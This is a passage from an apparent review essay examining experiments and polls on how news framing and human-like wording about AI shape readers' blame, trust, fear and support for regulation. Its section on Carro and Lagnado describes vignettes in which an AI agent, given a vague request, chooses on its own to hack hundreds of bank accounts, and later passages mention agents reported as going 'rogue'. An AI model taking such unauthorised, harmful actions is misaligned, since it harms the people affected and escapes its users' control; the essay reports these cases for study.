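Here a is the effect of wording on readers at the zero point of the experience scale, and c is the change in that effect as experience rises. For ratings of the AI, a was negative (z = −1.86, where z is the estimate divided by its standard error) and c was positive (z = 2.13, p = 0.032). Petersen and Almor take this to mean that novices blamed the AI more after reading the human-like version and that this difference disappeared or reversed with experience.

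For the company, a was again negative (z = −2.01) and c again positive (z = 2.42, p = 0.015). If both models code the wording the same way, these signs should mean that novices blamed the company more after the human-like version and only experienced readers blamed it less. Petersen and Almor instead report that everyone blamed it less, experienced readers most of all. Reversing the code wouldn't produce that result either, because a positive c would then make the fall smaller among experienced readers. Either a printed sign or the interpretation must be wrong. The company's slightly higher raw average fits novices blaming it more, since most of the students were novices. The data are public, so anyone could rerun the model to settle this.

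The same result has a smaller mismatch. The article gives p = 0.036 for the company's z of −2.01, but that z corresponds to a p of about 0.044. A z of −2.10 would give 0.036, so the last two digits may have been swapped. Both p-values are below the usual cut-off of 0.05, so this mismatch alone doesn't change whether the result is statistically significant.

The number of tests matters more. For each of the three parties, the study tested the effect of wording both by itself and in combination with experience, making six tests. The three significant results have p-values between 0.015 and 0.036, above the threshold of about 0.008 that a strict correction for six tests would require. The sample size is also hard to defend. Petersen and Almor had no estimate of the effect beforehand, and they justify stopping at 122 people because the fit of the model for the AI had barely changed over the last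 15. But that fit also reflects AI experience, the strongest predictor, so it could stabilize while the effect of wording remained uncertain.

Experience with AI made a much clearer difference than wording did. The least experienced quarter of the students rated the AI's responsibility at 60 on average, and the most experienced quarter rated it at 34. But few of the students knew much about AI. Their median self-rating was 10 out of 100, and the article's graphs treat anyone above about 20 as experienced.

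Two features of the design could have hidden a real effect. Both versions end with a lawsuit against Health A.I., which reminds every reader that a company exists, whereas a news story can leave the company out. The study also excluded people who hadn't realized that an AI was involved, one of whom recalled that "an online Dr. passed out a medication". Readers who mistake Dr. A.I. for a human doctor may be the ones critics worry about.

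The larger experiment by Hou and colleagues found moderate evidence that human-like wording did not affect how people ranked the user, the company and the AI by responsibility.

### Reading "the AI decided" more easily

In the doctoral dissertation *Anthropomorphism in Language and Thought*, Petersen (2025) tested whether human-like wording affects readers before they make any deliberate judgment. The study used eye-tracking, which records where readers look and for how long. People tend to linger or look back when a verb doesn't suit its subject, as in "the spoon hoped". After exposure to agentive wording, readers had less trouble with sentences that gave an AI a verb normally reserved for living things.

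In other experiments in the dissertation, agentive wording made people hold AIs more responsible for good outcomes as well as bad ones, which suggests that readers were not only looking for someone to blame. The effects were strongest among people who already tended to see human qualities in things. In the Dr. A.I. experiment, however, a questionnaire on that tendency did not improve the predictions, so the findings conflict on who is susceptible.

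Easier reading is weak evidence of a changed belief, though. People easily read "the market panicked" without believing that markets feel fear. The eye-tracking result suggests that human-like wording becomes more natural with use, which may help explain how it spreads, but it doesn't show that readers who find "the AI decided" natural blame the company less.

### Does the company's blame fall, or only its share?

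The best evidence that people blame an AI more when they see a mind in it comes from three studies in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024). In one of them, 180 people each read three stories adapted from real scandals, such as one about an AI that tagged photographs of Black people as gorillas. They rated how much of a mind the AI had and then divided 100 percent of the responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point on the seven-point mind scale, people assigned 3.8 percentage points more of the responsibility to the AI and about 3 fewer to the company. The programmer's and the government's shares did not reliably fall.

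That was only a correlation, so Joo next varied how the AI was described. Some participants read about "Tay", a tall 30-year-old who had a dog, liked hiking and decided the order in which a university's medical workers got their vaccines. Others read about a nameless program doing the same job. The description of Tay raised the average mind rating from 2.3 to 3.0 out of 7, and blame on the AI rose by 0.66 points on a seven-point scale. This time, participants rated each party separately, and blame on the company did not fall. The humans involved got slightly more blame, but the increase was not reliable.

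In the remaining study, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. One version called it Tony, "a fun-loving guy" who plays the guitar. Joo again had people divide 100 percent of the blame, and in the Tony version the AI's share was higher and the company's was lower. The p-values were 0.04 and 0.045, but Joo used one-tailed tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction. Ordinary two-tailed tests would give about 0.09 for both. Also, Joo had predicted only that some other party's blame would fall, without naming the company.

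When people have to divide a fixed total of blame, the company's share can fall even if they blame the company as much as before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks the company deserves 8 points of blame and the AI 2. The company's share is 8 ÷ (8 + 2), or 80 percent. If a human-like description then persuades the reader that the AI deserves 4 points, the company's share drops to 8 ÷ (8 + 4), or 67 percent.

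Joo's separate ratings suggest that human-like wording leads readers to blame the machine as well as the company. They don't support the idea that readers blame the company less, which is what critics usually mean when they say such wording takes blame off companies. Readers who blame both could still want the company fined, sued or regulated as much as ever.

The share of blame still matters when people have to pick one culprit, as in a short headline, or divide responsibility, as when a court apportions damages. Petersen and Almor point out that some companies have already argued that they aren't legally responsible for what their chatbots tell people. Air Canada made this argument and lost. If the tribunal had accepted the chatbot as a separate culprit, the customer could not have collected any damages assigned to it.

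The press release about Joo's research, in Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* (2024), says that separate ratings showed no reduction in blame on the company. It then quotes Joo, without that qualification, as saying that a human-like AI reduces "blame on human stakeholders".

Joo's descriptions, which include details such as having a dog, are also much more human-like than those in ordinary news, where a reporter might write that a chatbot "admitted" something. Even Tay and Tony got mind ratings of only about 3 out of 7, and participants in all three studies blamed the company more than the AI.

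### Users, developers and machines

In Joo's stories and the Dr. A.I. story, the AI did harm while doing its assigned job. Newer AI agents can choose their own methods, so it can be unclear who decided on the harmful step. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) wrote versions of one story in which an AI hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank. British and American participants rated how much the AI and its user, Henry Brown, were to blame, on separate scales from 0 to 100.

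| What happened | Blame on Brown | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Brown told the AI to get money by hacking the bank | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| Brown told it to "generate money quickly", and it chose hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Brown only mentioned his political plans, and it chose both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Blame on the AI rose by 26 points when the AI, rather than Brown, chose the crime. By comparison, rewording the story of Dr. A.I. changed the AI's average by less than one point. People seem to pay a good deal of attention to who made the decision when a story includes that information.

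This complicates a blanket rule against words like "decided". In the version where Brown made only a vague request, "the AI decided to hack the bank" is true of the story and affects whom readers should blame. "Brown used an AI to hack the bank" avoids the human-like verb but misleads readers about Brown.

People still didn't treat the machine quite like a person. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a human to make money and the human chose hacking, the human got 94 points of blame, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same choice. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found no such difference in stories about driving, medicine and war, where blame depended on who had broken the rules, not on whether that was a human or a machine. In one of their three studies, however, the more people blamed one party, the less they blamed the other.

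Carro and Lagnado then added the AI's developer to the scenario, which had either skipped its safety tests or found the danger and released the product anyway. Participants saw the developer as a major cause of the harm. Where the AI had chosen to hack, they rated the developer and the AI about equally as causes. Ratings of the AI hardly changed from the earlier version without a developer, but ratings of Brown, the user, fell.

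If news readers react the same way, a story that leaves out the company, such as "a man used a chatbot to feed his delusions", shifts blame mainly to the user.

Another result suggests that machines can draw blame away from people even when participants don't have to divide a fixed amount of blame. When the story split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a separate tool that carried it out, blame on Brown for his vague request fell from 50 to 28. The developer wasn't in that story, so we don't know whether a company would also be blamed less. These comparisons are also less reliable than comparisons within one study, because Carro and Lagnado recruited the groups for different studies, and the groups' average ages were about 38 and 45.

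None of this research varied the verbs while keeping the facts the same. It suggests that telling readers what a company did, such as skipping a safety test, reliably leads them to hold the company responsible, even in a story where the AI "took the initiative".

### Whom the newspapers hold responsible

In *Framing Generative AI*, Lee and Park (2026) recorded the ethical concerns that articles in *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* raised about generative AI (AI that produces content such as text and images), and whom the articles held responsible for causing and solving the problems. The articles placed responsibility at the level of society more often than at the level of individuals.

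This counts against one version of the complaint, that the press holds users responsible for whatever goes wrong. It is weaker evidence about companies because "society" is a broad category. An article that blames weak regulation gives readers a different idea of who should act from one that blames OpenAI's testing. Comparing individuals with society also doesn't separate machines from their makers, which is the distinction critics care about. A newspaper could assign most responsibility to society and still print stories like those about Grok's "apology".

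To examine this complaint, a content analysis would start with stories in which an AI product did harm. For each story, coders would record whether the article presents the AI as the one acting, whether it names the maker, and whether it describes anything the maker did or failed to do. Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that describing the maker's conduct matters a great deal to readers, and an article can do so with or without human-like verbs.

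## Do alarming or hopeful stories change trust, fear and support for regulation?

A newspaper can make readers fear or welcome AI through its choice of facts, even if it never describes a machine as thinking or deciding. Experiments on risk and benefit framing, which test that choice, mostly find larger effects than experiments on human-like wording.

### Two articles about the same technology

In a May 2024 survey experiment, published in *Science Communication* in 2025, 829 Americans read a hopeful mock news article about AI and 877 read an alarming one, each a little over 400 words long. A control group of 1,330 read only a short definition of AI, which the other two groups also saw. The hopeful article, "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All," promised more accurate diagnoses, more efficient work, better public safety through facial recognition, and lessons tailored to each student.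 The alarming article covered the same subjects and warned, for example, that students might stop learning to write and would spend more time with devices than with teachers.

The table shows how far each group's average answers on seven-point scales differed from the control group's.

| Question | Hopeful article | Alarming article |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
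| Whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No reliable change | +0.21 |
| Trust in science to solve problems | No reliable change | −0.22 |
| Scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | No reliable change | +0.31 |

The alarming article had more effect than the hopeful one on every question. It changed beliefs about AI almost four times as much as it changed views on regulation, which fits the idea that a text affects people's policy preferences less than their beliefs. The hopeful article increased support for developing AI without reducing support for government regulation, and a person can consistently hold both views.

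The published figures for the second and third questions are identical, which may be a copying error. The groups may also not be quite comparable, because the researchers ended the survey for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, a rule that could not apply to the control group. If all three groups were the same size at first, more than a third of the people who received an article dropped out, and those who stayed may have been more interested in AI. This affects comparisons with the control group more than the comparison between the two articles, whose readers ended up 1.2 points apart on AI's effects.

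Short messages seem to do much less. In an earlier experiment by Bingaman and others, 58 percent of people who read no message supported developing AI, compared with 59 percent of those who read a sentence about AI solving the world's problems and 55 percent of those who read one that mentioned the end of humanity. Most people's exposure to AI news probably falls between one sentence and a one-sided article, and it includes both hopes and warnings.

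### Support for stopping AI

People who see AI as risky also tend to support regulating it more, according to *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries. That correlation can't show whether a frightening story would increase support for regulation, because people who already distrust technology companies might hold both views regardless of news coverage.

In June 2024, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke divided 1,985 Americans into four groups of about 500 for an experiment reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024). One group read examples of political campaigns using AI to deceive voters. Another read about campaigns using it for internal work, a third read about campaigns using it to reach voters, and the fourth read nothing. Everyone then said whether they agreed that the development and use of powerful AI should stop immediately and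 be forbidden "for the time being". Of those who had read about deception, 38 percent agreed, compared with 29 percent of those who had read nothing. With groups of this size, the true rise could be anything from about 3 to 15 points. Reading about deception also raised support for stricter oversight of AI in elections and for putting safety ahead of innovation.

In a further experiment with 4,451 people, Jungherr and colleagues specified which party was responsible for the deception. Some participants read about deception by Democratic candidates and others by Republican ones. Neither party became less popular, even among its opponents. But Democratic participants became more supportive of a halt to AI, whichever party was responsible.

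A story in which campaigners misused AI turned some readers against the technology but did not hurt the campaigners. Critics fear that human-like wording shifts blame from people to machines. Something similar happened here, even though the texts described people using AI as a tool.

Probably not everyone who agreed with the statement wanted a halt, because answers to such questions depend on the alternatives offered. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) is based on a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely US voters. *The AI Safety Majority*, the institute's summary, reports that 57 percent would ban a local data center that operated under no AI-specific rules. When the alternative was a data center with mandatory safeguards, support for a ban fell to 38 percent. The institute is an advocacy group and the result suits its case, but the same caution applies to any survey about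 bans. Some of the extra nine percent in the election experiment may have wanted some kind of action and chosen a drastic option because it was the one offered.

The kind of danger in a story may matter as well. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues had 1,063 Americans compare 18 short messages about AI, covering six themes. In each of 15 rounds, a participant saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Participants found messages about jobs and children most compelling and messages about extinction least compelling. The researchers, who want the public to press for regulation, conclude that extinction is not an effective theme for engaging people.

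That conclusion goes further than their method allows. Ranking messages shows which ones do better than others, but not whether the top one would lead anyone to sign a petition or whether the bottom one would have no effect. In the researchers' own focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the subject with politics, and they often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

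Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at internet searches, which are closer to how people respond to real news. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press was reporting on suicides connected with chatbots. This suggests a few stories about identifiable victims can raise more interest in regulation than years of general warnings, although we can't know how searches would have changed without those stories.

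*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) cites an experiment by Heinrich and Witko in which stressing job losses raised support for regulating AI among people who knew more about technology. Their knowledge may have helped them see why the risk was serious.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that the essay *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made the same complaint that year in *Scientific American*. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a warning from Britain's House of Lords that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers from problems such as cyber attacks and disinformation.

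Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from present harms. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024, the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third with 4,800 Americans. A control group saw nothing. Everyone else saw five headlines with their opening lines, all about one theme (AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms, or its benefits). To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of *The New York Times*.

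Participants then judged what AI could cause, how likely this was within ten years, and how significant the impact would be. On a five-point scale, the catastrophe headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim is right, the same headlines should lower concern about present harms. The table shows how that concern differed from the control group's.

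| Question about present harms | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could AI cause them? (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Could AI cause them? (1 to 10) | | | +0.14 |
| How likely are they? (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How significant would their impact be? (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, so people who had read about catastrophe were, if anything, slightly more worried about present harms. The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in how significant people thought the impact of present harms would be. On its own, this result would easily pass the usual test of statistical significance. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if none of the effects were real, about three or four would still pass that test by chance. They therefore adjusted their p-values, and the adjusted value for this result was 0.051,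 just above the 0.05 cut-off.

A result at 0.051 is hardly different from one at 0.049, so the second experiment does contain some evidence of distraction. The better reason for doubting it is that the third experiment found nothing similar. There, the estimate was +0.11 with an unadjusted p-value of 0.45, which implies a standard error of about 0.15. The 95 percent confidence interval is therefore

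0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.15, or roughly −0.18 to +0.40

The third experiment is evidence against a fall of more than about a fifth of a point on a ten-point scale, but it can't rule out a smaller one. "Does not distract" here means that the researchers found no consistent fall and that any fall is probably small. They describe the findings on impact as "mixed" in the results section, but state them more strongly in the title and abstract.

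The estimates from the second and third experiments differ by more than chance would usually produce. The second experiment included Britons and asked each participant to rate one randomly chosen statement about present harms, while participants in the third rated all the statements. The simple average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.15 points.

Even if the fall on this question is real, it might not mean that people were distracted from present harms. Someone who has just read about the end of humanity may call biased hiring software less significant by comparison but worry about it as much as before. The −0.42 and the +0.36 for likelihood come from the same experiment, so its participants may have seen present harms as somewhat more likely but somewhat less significant.

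The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Hoes as saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones. That is a fair reading, but it leaves open whether such discussion sometimes reduces attention to present risks where attention is scarce.

### Editors and legislators

Hoes and Gilardi tested members of the public, so their results provide little evidence about institutions such as newspapers, legislatures and foundations. A reader can worry about two things at once more easily than a newspaper can lead with two stories. A legislature has a limited number of hearings, and a foundation that funds one kind of research has less money for another. Freire and colleagues also distinguish between the public and institutions, and cite Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who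 argue that influential agendas for governing AI make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the institutional claim into steps. Critics hold that talk of extinction brings hype and investment, gives technology executives a prominent role, and lets companies steer debate towards the future. For each effect, one has to ask whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it takes attention away from present harms. Executives who oppose regulation while promoting self-regulation could divert attention in this way, but companies also have a commercial reason to talk about present harms, which can damage their brands.

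Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had supported the distraction argument, responded to Hoes and Gilardi's article by saying that he had been wrong. He also doubted that events had borne out the version of the argument about advocacy groups. He pointed to cases since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI in which people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms had benefited from each other's efforts.

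Neither his examples nor the critics' settle whether extinction stories draw attention away from present harms. Researchers could test this better by following newspapers or parliamentary committees over time and checking whether they give present harms less attention when extinction is in the news than they otherwise would have. Researchers could also test the reverse, since stories about deepfakes might draw attention away from catastrophic risks.

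### Trust in AI and trust in the news

*The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) compares news about AI with news about other science. In March and April 2024, 1,491 people from a nationally representative US panel each read three one-paragraph texts, on language, medicine and dating. For half of them, all three texts were about AI. After each text, participants rated how much they trusted the advance it described.

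| Subject | AI text | Other science text | Trust in the AI advance, relative to the other (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | An algorithm that detects cervical cancer in images | An mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer | −0.23 |
| Language | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | How babies learn language from rhythm | −0.75 |
| Dating | Relationships with chatbots such as Replika | The brain chemistry of romantic love | −1.22 |

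The researchers describe these gaps as AI news decreasing trust, but the experiment can't show a decrease because no participants read an unrelated text or rated their trust in these advances beforehand. The AI texts may even have raised trust in AI from a lower starting point.

The paired advances are also different kinds of things. Trusting a finding about babies means believing it is true, while trusting GPT-4 could mean relying on it to translate a letter. The cancer texts are the closest match, since both describe a medical tool, and they produced the smallest gap. That gap was almost zero (0.03) among men and 0.35 among women.

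Nikolova and Angrisani also asked whether each text made people afraid or excited, whether they understood the advance, and whether it could benefit humanity. The gap in trust was most strongly linked to fear for language, excitement for medicine, and perceived benefit for dating. People may therefore distrust an AI product because it seems pointless, even if it doesn't frighten them. Participants answered these questions alongside the one about trust, so the answers don't show which feeling caused which.

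News about AI can also affect trust in the people who report it. Dobber, Hameleers and colleagues (2025), in *A Beacon of Trustworthiness in a Sea of Disinformation*, expected that stories about AI's power to deceive would make people unsure what was true and send them back to professional journalism for reliable information. In June 2023 they gave 658 people in the Netherlands an article in the style of the news site Nu.nl. Five versions were about generative AI and disinformation: one was neutral, one was alarmist, one stressed what people could lose, one stressed what they could gain, and one played down the threat. A control group read about older workers.

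Readers of two of the five articles trusted journalism less than the control group did. On a seven-point scale, the difference was 0.44 points for the alarmist article and 0.35 points for the one about losses. The other three articles had no reliable effect. A strict correction for the five comparisons would require a p-value below 0.01. The alarmist article just meets that standard (about 0.007), but the article about losses doesn't (0.03).

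Dobber and colleagues measured uncertainty by showing participants four captioned news pictures, two real and two AI-generated, and asking whether each was real and how sure they were. None of the articles made people reliably less sure than the control group. The articles also didn't change how much journalism people intended to use or how important they thought it was to verify news.

Dobber and colleagues suggest that a warning about fakes makes people suspicious of all information, including journalism. But readers may also have thought less of reporters because the article was sensational and looked like a story from a familiar news site. The experiment can't separate these explanations, or show that alarm was the cause, because readers of the alarmist article did not differ reliably from readers of the neutral article about AI. The story was also about disinformation, which directly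 concerns journalism. A story about AI and jobs might not affect trust in reporters.

### Facts against wording

These researchers used scales of different lengths, so dividing each change by the length of its scale (4 points for a 1-to-5 scale, 6 for a 1-to-7 scale) gives a rough common measure.

| What people read | What changed | Change as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming article (*Science Communication*) | Beliefs about AI's effects | −13% |
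| Alarming article (*Science Communication*) | Support for developing AI | −11% |
| Alarming article (*Science Communication*) | Importance of regulation | +4% |
| Hopeful article (*Science Communication*) | Support for developing AI | +4% |
| Catastrophe headlines (Hoes and Gilardi) | Belief that AI could cause a catastrophe | +6 to +7% |
| Alarmist article (Dobber and colleagues) | Trust in journalism | −7% |
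| Human-like instead of machine-like wording (Hou and colleagues) | Views on losing control, safety testing and AI's effect on society | Under 1% |

The comparison somewhat overstates the articles' relative effect, because their readers were compared with people who read little or nothing about AI, while Hou and colleagues compared two versions of the same long text. Still, in that study, the packet about AI's dangers also changed some views far more than wording did. An editor who worries about frightening readers therefore has more reason to think about which events and experts a story includes than about whether it says the chatbot "decided" something.

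The researchers measured all of these effects in a single sitting, so nobody knows whether the nine-point rise in support for halting AI would have lasted until the election. Jungherr and colleagues point out that a short text could also understate the effect of repeated and more emotional coverage. The experiments that compared stories took place in 2023 and 2024, before the break-ins by AI agents that reporters described as systems going "rogue". People who have read about those incidents may respond less to another warning because they have already changed their minds, or they may respond more because the danger now seems real.

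No published experiment seems to have tested whether human-like wording or an AI interview changes support for a specific rule, such as a pause, a licensing requirement or making companies liable for their chatbots. The closest outcome Hou and colleagues measured was confidence that safety testing can prevent harm. Freire and colleagues think human-like framing may make speculative dangers more vivid, but they consider its causal role an open question.

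An experimenter could add the question about halting AI to a study that varies only the wording. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in support from 29 to 38 percent, the study would need about 430 readers in each group. To have the same chance of detecting a two-point rise, the study would need more than 8,000 in each group, so even the 10,800 people in Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments would be too few.

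## How much of what the public believes about AI comes from the news?

Experiments can show how an article affects readers within an hour, but not how much of what people believe about AI came from articles, because participants already have opinions when they arrive. Surveys can show what those opinions are, though the answers depend a good deal on how pollsters ask the questions.

### Does the public think AI has a mind?

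The Sentience Institute, a US research group, has surveyed Americans about sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel, since 2021 in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. In late 2024, 17 percent of 1,099 adults said sentient AI already existed, 45 percent said it did not, and 38 percent weren't sure (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, 2026). In the 2023 survey, about one in five said it existed, according to *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024). The difference could be due to chance.

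Pauketat and colleagues put the same questions to 1,510 people from Prolific, the website where Hou and colleagues recruited readers for their wording experiment. Only 11 percent said sentient AI existed. Sixty-four percent had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29 percent of the other sample. An experiment on Prolific can still compare two wordings fairly, since both groups come from the same pool, but its participants may react differently from people who have never used a chatbot.

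Other researchers have worded the question differently. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 825 American adults in May 2024 how likely it was that AI systems already had subjective experience, such as perceiving or feeling pleasure. For *Seven in ten say animals, nature, or robots can experience feelings* (2026), Verasight asked 1,000 Americans whether they agreed that "non-human entities (e.g., animals, nature, or robots)" have feelings.

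| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pauketat and colleagues, main sample | Do sentient robots or AIs exist? | 17% yes |
| Pauketat and colleagues, Prolific | The same | 11% yes |
| Dreksler and colleagues | How probable is it that AI has subjective experience now? | Median 5%, average 16% |
| Verasight | Do animals, nature or robots have feelings? | 68% agree |

The 68 percent is nearly useless as evidence about robots, because anyone who thinks dogs feel pain could agree. The median of 5 percent means at least half the participants gave a probability of 5 percent or less, while the much higher average shows that a minority gave far larger ones. Someone who thinks the chance is 5 percent might tick "no" or "not sure" in the AIMS survey, but would count as a believer under a low enough bar. In an early survey of 300 Americans that Colombatto and Fleming published in 2024, a majority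 allowed some possibility that ChatGPT was conscious.

In July 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,110 Americans to compare AI with people. On questions that require factual knowledge, 44 percent thought AI was better and 18 percent thought it was worse. On complex reasoning, 33 percent thought it was better and 28 percent worse, and on creativity, 25 percent thought it was better and 37 percent worse. These answers show how well people think AI performs, but we can't tell from them whether people think it understands anything or has aims of its own, which are also parts of having a mind.

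People may connect what an AI can do with whether it has subjective experience. Most of the public sample in the study by Dreksler and colleagues thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. Among the 582 AI researchers who answered the same questions, there was no ability that a majority thought required it. A reader who shares the majority public view could read an accurate report about a novel written by an AI and conclude that the AI has experiences, whatever verbs the reporter used.

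### Trust and worry

Americans are more worried than hopeful about AI. The AP-NORC Center, a polling organization run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026 (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). It found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly, 8 percent too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace. Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

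Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 and found that 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while 9 percent were more excited than concerned. A year earlier, the figures were 50 and 10 percent.

Small changes in a question can shift poll results. In a YouGov poll in early May 2026, 71 percent of Americans said AI was moving too fast. When YouGov asked a similar question about three weeks later, 71 percent of Democrats, 66 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of independents said so, which puts the national figure below 71 percent.

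Offering "not sure" as an answer seems to matter less for this question. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), based on a February survey, 16 percent chose "not sure", but 63 percent still said "too quickly", almost the same as in the AP-NORC poll. Smaller shares than in the AP-NORC poll said the pace was about right (19 percent) or too slow (2 percent).

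The share of respondents who thought AI was moving too fast hardly differed between polls in February and September, though in between newspapers ran stories about OpenAI's agents going "rogue". This hints that even a burst of alarming coverage leaves general opinion much as it was. But the polls came from different pollsters who offered different answer options, so the comparison could miss a change of several points.

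How much people trust AI depends on the task. In February 2026, 35 percent of Americans told YouGov that they trusted AI at least a fair amount, and 58 percent trusted it little or not at all. In another YouGov survey a few weeks later, 47 percent trusted it at least a fair amount to provide accurate information, 38 percent to create original ideas, 32 percent to make unbiased decisions and 23 percent to make ethical ones.

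### Twelve thousand metaphors

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, avoided some of these problems by letting people choose their own words. In each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, they asked about 1,000 Americans on Prolific to complete the sentence "AI is like" and give a reason. One participant compared AI to an uncle who has a lot to say and is right half the time. In total, they collected 11,790 usable metaphors.

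The researchers used software to group similar answers and then sorted the groups into 20 types by hand. Tools and brains were the most common, at 10 percent each, followed by search engines at 9 percent, and assistants and robots at 8 percent each. Only 3 percent compared AI to a teacher, 2 percent to a friend, 1 percent to a god and half a percent to a thief.

To measure how human-like the metaphors were, the researchers used AnthroScore, the program that checks whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence better than "it". They also scored each metaphor for warmth and competence by comparing it with lists of words people associate with each quality. Over the study, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 percent and average warmth by 41 percent, while average competence fell by 8 percent. Comparisons with teachers, friends and assistants became more common, and those with computers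 and search engines became rarer.

These are relative changes, so they can sound larger than they are. For example, using invented numbers, a rise from 30 to 40 percent of metaphors is an increase of about a third. A rise in warmth from 0.05 to 0.07, also invented, would be an increase of 40 percent, though warmth scores run from −1 to 1.

People can also use a human-like metaphor without believing that AI has a mind. "AI is like a professor because it always has the answer" counts as human-like, but it means that AI knows a lot. Over nearly the same period, the share of Americans in the AIMS survey who thought sentient AI existed did not rise. The simplest explanation for both results is that people grew more comfortable comparing AI to a person without becoming more convinced that it feels anything. However, the samples differ, and Prolific's users may have changed in ways the wider public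 did not.

Cheng and colleagues then tested how well the metaphors predicted trust in AI. Age, gender, race, the month of the survey and how much people used AI explained 12 percent of the variation in trust. Adding the type of metaphor explained another 3 percent, and adding human-likeness, warmth and competence explained 6 percent more, leaving 79 percent unexplained. Frequency of use was the strongest single predictor, followed closely by warmth and competence. Human-likeness also predicted higher trust, but less strongly.

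These results do not show that a metaphor causes trust. Each person answered only once, and those who already trust AI may be more inclined to call it a friend. Everyone also wrote their metaphor before answering the questions about trust, so calling AI a thief may have led somebody to answer more harshly. The researchers did not ask about news reading. They considered the changes alongside the spread of AI assistants and the release of models such as GPT-4, which are at least as plausible a cause as newspaper articles.

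### Why a correlation with news reading proves little

The AIMS researchers asked how often people read or watch material about AI, but their question combined news with films, comics, product descriptions and academic papers. In the breakdown that Pauketat and colleagues published, people with more exposure to AI tended to attribute more of a mind to it and to see it as less of a threat. These results can't isolate the effect of news.

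Even a survey that asked only about news would not show whether the news shaped people's beliefs or their beliefs led them to the news. Someone who finds AI fascinating will click on more stories about it, and websites will then show them more. Using AI could also lead people both to read about it and to form beliefs about it. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 91 percent of heavy users of AI had heard at least a moderate amount about it, compared with 53 percent of people who had not used it in the past month. Among heavy users, 29 percent expected AI's effect on the US to be positive, against 9 percent of non-users. If a researcher found that well-informed people like AI more, the reason might be that they are more likely to use it.

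A panel, which questions the same people more than once, helps with this. A simple version of the analysis is

belief in summer = a + b × belief in spring + c × news reading in spring

Here c shows whether people who read more news changed their minds more than others who started with the same belief. If heavy readers already held different views at the start, b would account for that. The researcher can also test the reverse, whether belief in spring predicts news reading in summer. A panel still can't rule out a third cause that appears between the two surveys, such as a new job that involves AI.

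The Annenberg survey didn't measure news reading, but 1,241 people answered it in both February–March and June–July 2026, so it does show how stable opinions are. People's answers about AI's effect on the country in the two periods had a correlation of 0.64, and the share expecting a negative effect changed little, from 42 to 39 percent.

Opposition to building data centers nearby rose from 49 to 61 percent within four months, while opinion on AI in general did not change much. News may have contributed to the rise, as may electricity bills, neighbours and local campaigns. The difference is a reason for surveys to ask about specific policies as well as general attitudes to AI.

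### Chatbots, companies, films and friends

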